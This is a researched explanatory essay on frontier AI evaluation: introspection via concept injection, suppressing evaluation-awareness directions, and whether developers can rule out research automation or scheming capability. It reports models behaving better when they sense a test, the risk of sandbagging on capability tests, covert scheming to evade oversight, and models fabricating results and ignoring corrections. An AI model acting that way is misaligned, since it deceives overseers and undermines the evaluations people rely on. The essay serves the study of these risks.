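Multiplying a layer's activations by *J*, then applying the model's usual final step for scoring tokens, gives a list of words the model is disposed to produce, now or later. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although the model wrote only the sentence. In another experiment, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. It was about to answer "soccer", but when the researchers swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "rugby". This is good evidence that the model was using what the lens had found.

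The same study contains a clear case of the lens missing information that the model used. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective and supplied one, but "adjective" appeared in the lens's readings only when the researchers asked which part of speech would come next. The model had used the information both times, but the first time it was in a form that the lens did not pick up.

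The lens also works with single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and contributed to the same commentary as Dehaene and colleagues, reproduced the main findings on an open model. He still expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, and regards it mainly as a source of hypotheses.

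### Can a model notice a planted thought?

Conversation alone can hardly test for introspection, a human capability, because a model can imitate people's descriptions of their thoughts without examining its own internal states. The experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first published in 2025, address this problem by inserting a known concept into a model's activations and asking whether the model detects it.

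To find the activations for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations when a prompt asked about bread and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one, while adding the bread activations partway through the network. Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if the model coherently reported a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Without the requirement to report the thought first, a model could write "bread", read its own answer and infer that something was wrong.

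At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. With nothing injected, Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials, though by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Some failures were odd, such as when Lindsey injected "ocean" and Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

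To check whether the injections just made the model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey repeated them with unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. The injection might also make the model more inclined to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought might be the easiest way to do so. In a variant where the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

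Other objections are stronger. When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. For introspection, Lindsey requires the model to represent that it has a certain thought, not merely turn the thought into words. The experiments support this only indirectly, because a model that merely turned the thought into words would say something like "bread", which doesn't answer a yes-or-no question. The models often described how the thought felt, and Lindsey suspects that they made up many of these details.

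### Denials in the last few layers

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model whose parameters are public. They injected the concept while the model processed a fixed opening exchange and removed it before asking their question. With a plain question, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so anyone who read only its answers would have concluded that it noticed nothing.

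The researchers also read the intermediate layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% near layer 60 of 64, and the last few layers then lowered it. Adding a document about how a model might gain access to its earlier states raised the final probability to 39.9%, while the false alarm rate rose only to 0.8%.

Some of this may be general confusion. Injections hardly affected the answers to plain factual questions, but they raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under some prompts, these answers shifted more than the answers about injection. The model's ability to tell concepts apart is harder to explain as confusion. Under the best prompt, the researchers could read from a late layer which of nine concepts they had injected. This worked almost every time for "programming"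 but never for "cats" or "bread".

The prompt affected accuracy in ways that were hard to predict. A vague question padded with meaningless filler gave the highest accuracy, 84%. The document that helped Qwen reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines where the ability comes from, mainly in Google's Gemma3-27B. The table lists its results alongside the others. The figures for Claude count only reports of an injection that also identify the right concept, those for Gemma count any report of an injection, and those for Qwen are probabilities of a "yes" answer, so figures can safely be compared only within a model.

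| Model and condition | Concept injected | Nothing injected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% | 0% |
| Qwen, plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen, with explanatory document | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, pretraining only | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Gemma, fully trained | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma, fully trained, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

After pretraining, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not one was present, so its claims were not evidence that it could detect thoughts. OLMo, another model with public training stages, still lacked the ability after it was trained to imitate good answers. The ability first appeared when the developers later trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and the subject of the pairs made little difference.

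Later training apparently also taught Gemma to deny what it could detect. When the researchers removed the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%. Adding a single trained vector to the activations raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts left out of the vector's training, without increasing false alarms. One vector can add little new ability, so Gemma probably had most of the ability already.

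Inside the fully trained model, the researchers found features that responded to many different injected concepts and switched off other features that produce a default "no". The pretrained model lacked this circuit and could not tell injections from ordinary processing, so the internal and behavioural evidence agree. This is about as strong as a case for absence can be without a proof, although another circuit or prompt might still have allowed the model to detect injections.

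### How much of its own state a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to test which parts of a model's activations the model can report. They split the activations for each concept into a part that the lens could read, typically 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. Injecting the readable part led Sonnet 4.5 to report the concept nearly as often as injecting the lens's direction for the word did. Injecting the rest produced few reports, even at several times the strength. The model apparently represents far more about a concept than it can put into words when asked.

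In a related trial, the researchers injected nothing but made the model begin its answer by claiming to have detected a thought. The model then gave "elephant" as the most likely subject, a word that had already appeared in the lens's readings while the model was processing the question. The claim of an injection was false, but the choice of word seems to have come from the model's own internal state rather than a random guess.

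If introspecting means accurately reporting an internal state because one is in that state, these experiments refute the claim that language models cannot introspect at all. They don't show that models introspect as well as people do. Even the best Claude model missed most injections, and Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers bore little relation to how it had actually added them. People also give false explanations of their own choices, so a fair comparison would have to give people and models the same kind of task. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model feels anything when it reports a thought.

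### Suppressing the signs of a test

Researchers can also use directions in a model's activations to study evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, weakening its internal representation of being tested should change its behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an attempt to do this before the model's release.

The researchers recorded the model's activations for pairs of prompts, such as one describing an AI being tested in a simulated conversation and one describing an AI in an ordinary conversation. The difference between the activations gave them a direction associated with being tested, which they partly suppressed while the model took a range of tests. They tried four such directions. Because any interference might change the model's behaviour, they also suppressed directions from unrelated pairs as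 a control, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. They made the suppression about as strong as they could without causing the model's output to degenerate.

Suppressing the direction that distinguishes testing from conversation moderately increased bad behaviour in automated audits, mostly by making the model more willing to help users with harmful requests and to follow harmful instructions in its setup. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects. In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, bad behaviour stayed near zero whichever direction was suppressed. Scores on two sets of biology questions didn't change significantly, even when the researchers suppressed directions linked to refusal.

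The increase in the audits shows that some of the model's good behaviour depended on whatever that direction represents. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. In the second case, the same suspicion would protect real users too. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

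The lack of blackmail is harder to interpret because signs of test awareness remained after suppression. Anthropic looked for unstated awareness in Opus 4.6 using an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. Suppression almost stopped Opus 4.6 from remarking that it was in a test, but the oracle still found signs of awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts from the blackmail test. That share may be an overestimate, since one suggestive reading among 50 sampled tokens was enough for a transcript to count. The result makes it less likely that Opus 4.6 held back from blackmail only because of a strong signal along the suppressed directions, but a weaker signal may have been enough, or the model may have recognised tests in some other way. Gurnee and colleagues report that removing representations such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes brought out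 malicious behaviour that a model had otherwise concealed, so the outcome can depend on which representations are removed.

The unchanged biology scores are some evidence against sandbagging. As with Kaur's clean results, the strength of this evidence depends on how often the same intervention would raise the scores of a model known to be sandbagging. The result also covers only those biology questions, which were not among the tests for dangerous capabilities that Anthropic's safety policy requires. A model with a reason to hide its abilities would have more reason to do so on those tests.

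## Attempts by developers to rule out a human capability

Anthropic's safety policy requires certain tests to help the company decide which safeguards each new model needs. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, one question was whether the model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Such a model might speed up AI development so much that the company's methods of assessing risk could not keep up. For a model that can do this work, the policy requires Anthropic to make a written case that it has identified the main risks from a model with harmful goals of its own and reduced them to an acceptable level.

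Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, meaning that it could not do an ordinary human job. The company published enough of its reasoning for outsiders to follow it.

### Benchmarks that no longer ruled anything out

Anthropic had hoped to use tests much easier than a junior researcher's job to show that a model could not replace one. Any competent junior researcher should pass them, so a model that failed could not be ready to do the job. Passing would prove very little, because a model could pass the tests and still be unable to do the job.

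By February, Opus 4.6 was passing most of these tests. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on a set of scaled-down research projects would rule the capability out, and the model scored 0.612. Another test was to speed up a program that trains a small language model. An expert's version ran four times as fast as the original, and Opus 4.6's ran 34 times as fast. The model also had to optimise low-level code, and Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. The model's best result was 190-fold with the usual harness and 427-fold with an experimental one, so an evaluator using only the usual harness would have measured less than half of the speed-up it could achieve.

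Opus 4.6 still failed some tests. It solved an average of 21.2 out of 45 difficult software repairs, just below Anthropic's threshold of 22.5 for a lower level of autonomy. It was also asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, for an unfamiliar programming language. The compiler passed 66% of the harder checks, short of the required 90%. But Anthropic estimated that this task would take a human about 40 hours, and a junior researcher might well fail it too, so the failure did not show that the model couldn't do a junior researcher's job.

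Anthropic decided that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling the capability out. It also disclosed that its staff, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the test software and analyse the results. The company thought this posed little risk because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model, but a model that wanted to look weak would have had an opportunity to interfere.

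### Sixteen members of staff

The decision then rested mainly on the opinions of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in their own area after three months of improvements to the software and tools around it. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as none out of 16.

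The staff also said that the model sometimes finished a week of junior-level work in less than a day, with some guidance, but that it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans in light of new information, and lost track of large bodies of code. Anthropic also looked at how its employees used the model and found a significant number of real tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed and that a junior researcher would have found straightforward. These failures are better evidence than the survey because they came from attempts at the work in question, but Anthropic did not say how many there were.

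Anthropic admitted that its case was weaker than for any previous model and that it was in a "gray zone". As it had promised when it released the previous Opus model, it prepared a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. The company's safety argument therefore did not depend entirely on the claim that the model lacked the capability.

### METR's review of the survey

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the survey as part of a review of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several serious problems.

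The lowest answer staff could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Even if all 16 people had put it at 45%, Anthropic could have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

The wording may also have encouraged low estimates. In one table, Anthropic asked about capabilities that a junior researcher would have and "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, and an employee may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries. Anthropic could have made the check more even-handed by also questioning some of the other eleven, who could have misread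 the threshold too.

One of the five people never directly gave a new answer. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR suggested reporting instead that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one did not directly answer. It expected Anthropic to make this correction.

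METR also doubted that the staff could judge such a question accurately, because its randomised trials of how much AI helps software developers had made it sceptical of what people say about AI's effects on their own work. Sixteen opinions are also not comparable to sixteen failed attempts, because colleagues who use the same model with the same tools can easily share a mistaken view of what it could do with better ones.

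METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied substantially on outside evidence, including its own tests of the model. The public had also been using Opus 4.6 for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it had automated much of any dangerous field of research. Many users had good reason to try, and they could use prompts and harnesses that Anthropic had not thought of. But evidence from public use is available only after a release, so it cannot help a developer decide whether to release a model.

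METR's most far-reaching objection was that Anthropic had ruled out the possibility that AI could completely replace researchers, but AI progress could become dangerously fast even if it could not. This could happen if AI systems did all the coding, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people chose the direction of the research.

### From replacing researchers to speeding up research

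Anthropic later changed the threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the new version. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that a company can now reach the threshold in two ways. It can have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or it can observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it.

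Anthropic continued to report that its models could not replace its researchers. For Claude Opus 4.8, it cited examples of the model falling short of human researchers, such as fabricating things and ignoring corrections. A human researcher would soon lose the job for this, so the examples count against the model. They are weaker evidence about what the model could do with a harness that checked its results and repeated each correction until the model complied. In September, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5.5 as "far from substituting" for its scientists and engineers.

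The pace of progress was much harder to assess. According to Zinner, Anthropic reported in August that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. The company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", though *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, calls the rating noticeably less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, the reviewers calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

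METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a capabilities index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval includes values well below and well above 2, so these scores alone cannot show whether the pace had doubled.

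METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and its best guess was about 80%, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Human researchers remained in control of the work. Those with access to the strongest internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, but progress sped up by far less than that. Either they overestimated how much AI helped, as METR's earlier doubts about surveys would suggest, or progress depends heavily on things that AI does not yet speed up.

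Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that publishing the details would help other developers go faster. Even people at METR could read the threshold differently. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who thought after reading her colleagues' report that Anthropic had apparently crossed it already.

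On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. In a system card dated the day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is going.

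The claim about Opus 4.6 could still be true, since a model can speed up research without being able to do a junior researcher's whole job. Anthropic did not think that even Mythos 5.2 was close to replacing its staff. But the rapid progress that the original threshold was meant to warn of had apparently begun without AI replacing researchers, as METR had said it could. Correctly establishing that a model lacks a capability therefore gives little reassurance if the harm does not require that capability.

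### DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme

An argument that Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025 is also weakest where it links a capability to a harm. They wanted to show that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. They made an inability argument, which holds that a system is acceptable because it could not cause the harm even if it tried. This kind of safety argument is attractive mainly because the developer does not have to prove that the model has good goals, which is harder.

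Let *H* be the claim that the model can cause severe harm by scheming. Let *S* be the claim that it is as good as the most skilled humans at avoiding detection, and *A* the claim that it has situational awareness, a working knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it operates. The argument is then:

1. If *H*, then both *S* and *A*.
2. Either not *S* or not *A*.
3. Therefore, not *H*.

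The argument is valid. DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own analysis of possible threats. To support the second, it tested the model on tasks that stood in for real scheming, some requiring stealth and others situational awareness. The model did too poorly to suggest it had the abilities needed for severe harm.

Because the model only has to lack one of the two capabilities, the argument has a margin of safety if the tests' errors are independent. For example, if a model has both capabilities and each set of tests has a 10% chance of missing the one it looks for, both sets will miss only 1% of the time. However, a model that was sandbagging would fail both sets for the same reason, so the second set would add almost nothing.

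Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed DeepMind's argument as engineers would review a safety argument for an aircraft or a nuclear plant. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first examined the premise that an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found little evidence for this beyond the comparison with employees.

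They also offered counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary checks failed to stop a single bad change, so causing the damage required no stealth.

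Knight Capital's loss is too small to count as severe harm under the reviewers' definition, which starts at $1 billion. Both cases were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with a model that causes harm deliberately. The CrowdStrike case is still a good objection. If an honest mistake can get through the checks and do billions of dollars of damage, a deliberate change that looks like an honest mistake might do the same, and its author would not have to be very skilled at concealment.

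The reviewers asked whether each set of test results was more likely if the model lacked the capability than if it had it. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the capabilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use.

Barrett and colleagues developed this into a counter-case, an argument that the tests cannot justify the conclusion. The tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range of behaviour, and the tests of stealth were less independent than their number suggested. DeepMind had not made clear whether its claim covered only the model or also the tools and stored information it might have when deployed. It also had no proof that the model was not sandbagging. The reviewers drew on experience in other safety-critical industries to argue that behavioural tests alone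 are not enough for such a high-stakes decision when nobody can see how the system works.

Sandbagging is an especially awkward problem for this argument because it requires the abilities being tested. To fail a stealth test convincingly on purpose, a model needs some stealth and has to realise that it is being tested. The least and most capable models might therefore get the same low score. A middling model is easier to catch because it might hide its ability badly. DeepMind's tests work best if models improve gradually and evaluators see each stage. They are much less reassuring about a model that is far more capable than the one before it.

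The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on a release or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a release, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended. They also praised DeepMind for stating the argument clearly and publishing the tests, which allowed them to criticise both in detail. The argument's support, though weak, may have been enough for a 2025 model that had shown no sign of either capability at a dangerous level. But the argument goes out of date, because developers are working to increase one of the capabilities it requires to be missing, situational awareness, which makes a product more useful.

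Anthropic made a similar claim in its August report but relied on it less. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and listed among the limitations that these might be stronger than it believed. It also argued separately that the models probably did not have severely harmful goals and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage if some did. These arguments would be weaker if the inability claim were false, but they would still give some support to Anthropic's case.

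### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI had to make the same kind of decision about hacking. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a High level and a more dangerous Critical level. In February 2026, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, as it explained in *Path to Astra*, and it began releasing the model two days later. It gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking capabilities.

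The August announcement meant only that OpenAI could no longer defend the claim that Astra lacked the capability. The company changed how it handled the model on that basis, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had the capability. If it had waited for that conclusion, its staff would have spent those weeks working under weaker controls with a model that turned out to be at the Critical level.

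### Who has to prove what

The case for assuming a dangerous capability until someone excludes it is mainly about costs. Let *p* be the probability that a model has the capability, *L* the loss if the developer wrongly treats it as absent, and *C* the cost of taking precautions. On average, precautions that would prevent the loss are worth taking if

*pL* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*

If an undetected capability would cause a loss 100 times the cost of precautions, the developer should take precautions whenever the probability that the AI has the capability is above 1%. An AI's failure on tests seldom brings the probability that low, because tests can miss a capability.

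Rushing objects that this heuristic produces absurd credences, or degrees of belief. After every four-digit code has failed on the sealed box with number keys, the right code might still have five, six or seven digits. If each of these lengths were more likely than not until someone excluded it, their probabilities would add up to more than 150%, although at most one of them can be correct. Similarly, nobody can prove that a language model is unable to read Linear A, the undeciphered script of ancient Crete, because nobody has the right answers to mark it against, but it would be silly to conclude that the model probably can.

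The objection is correct about what people should believe, but the argument about costs doesn't require anyone to believe that the capability is present, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. The developer does need an estimate of *p*, and "we cannot rule it out" doesn't provide one, because it is equally true of a 30% chance and a one-in-a-billion chance. Anthropic's survey had the same defect. If precautions are worthwhile above 1%, the company needed to know whether its staff put the chance above or below that, but the form could not distinguish 1% from 49%. METR recommended adding an answer for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

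The burden of proof is also disputed among people who doubt that machines are intelligent at all, and who have often left it to others to prove that they are. An argument from 2026 is that such a blanket denial now needs positive support. Sceptics in Turing's day had seen only narrow machines, but a sceptic today has to account for systems such as Astra, which can work out unfamiliar games. Positive support could be a limit that follows from a system's design, or evidence that its successes depend on shortcuts that fail on new problems. One more example of a machine's mistake is not enough, because people make mistakes too.

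This argument does not work against narrower claims. Someone who says that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher can cite real tasks that it attempted and failed, and does not need a theory of intelligence. People who claim parity also still need evidence, since being good at unfamiliar games is not the same as being able to do a researcher's job. Two of Anthropic's staff at first thought that Opus 4.6 could already replace a junior colleague. The company could have asked them to give the model a junior colleague's work for a month, which would have tested both their claim and the company's.
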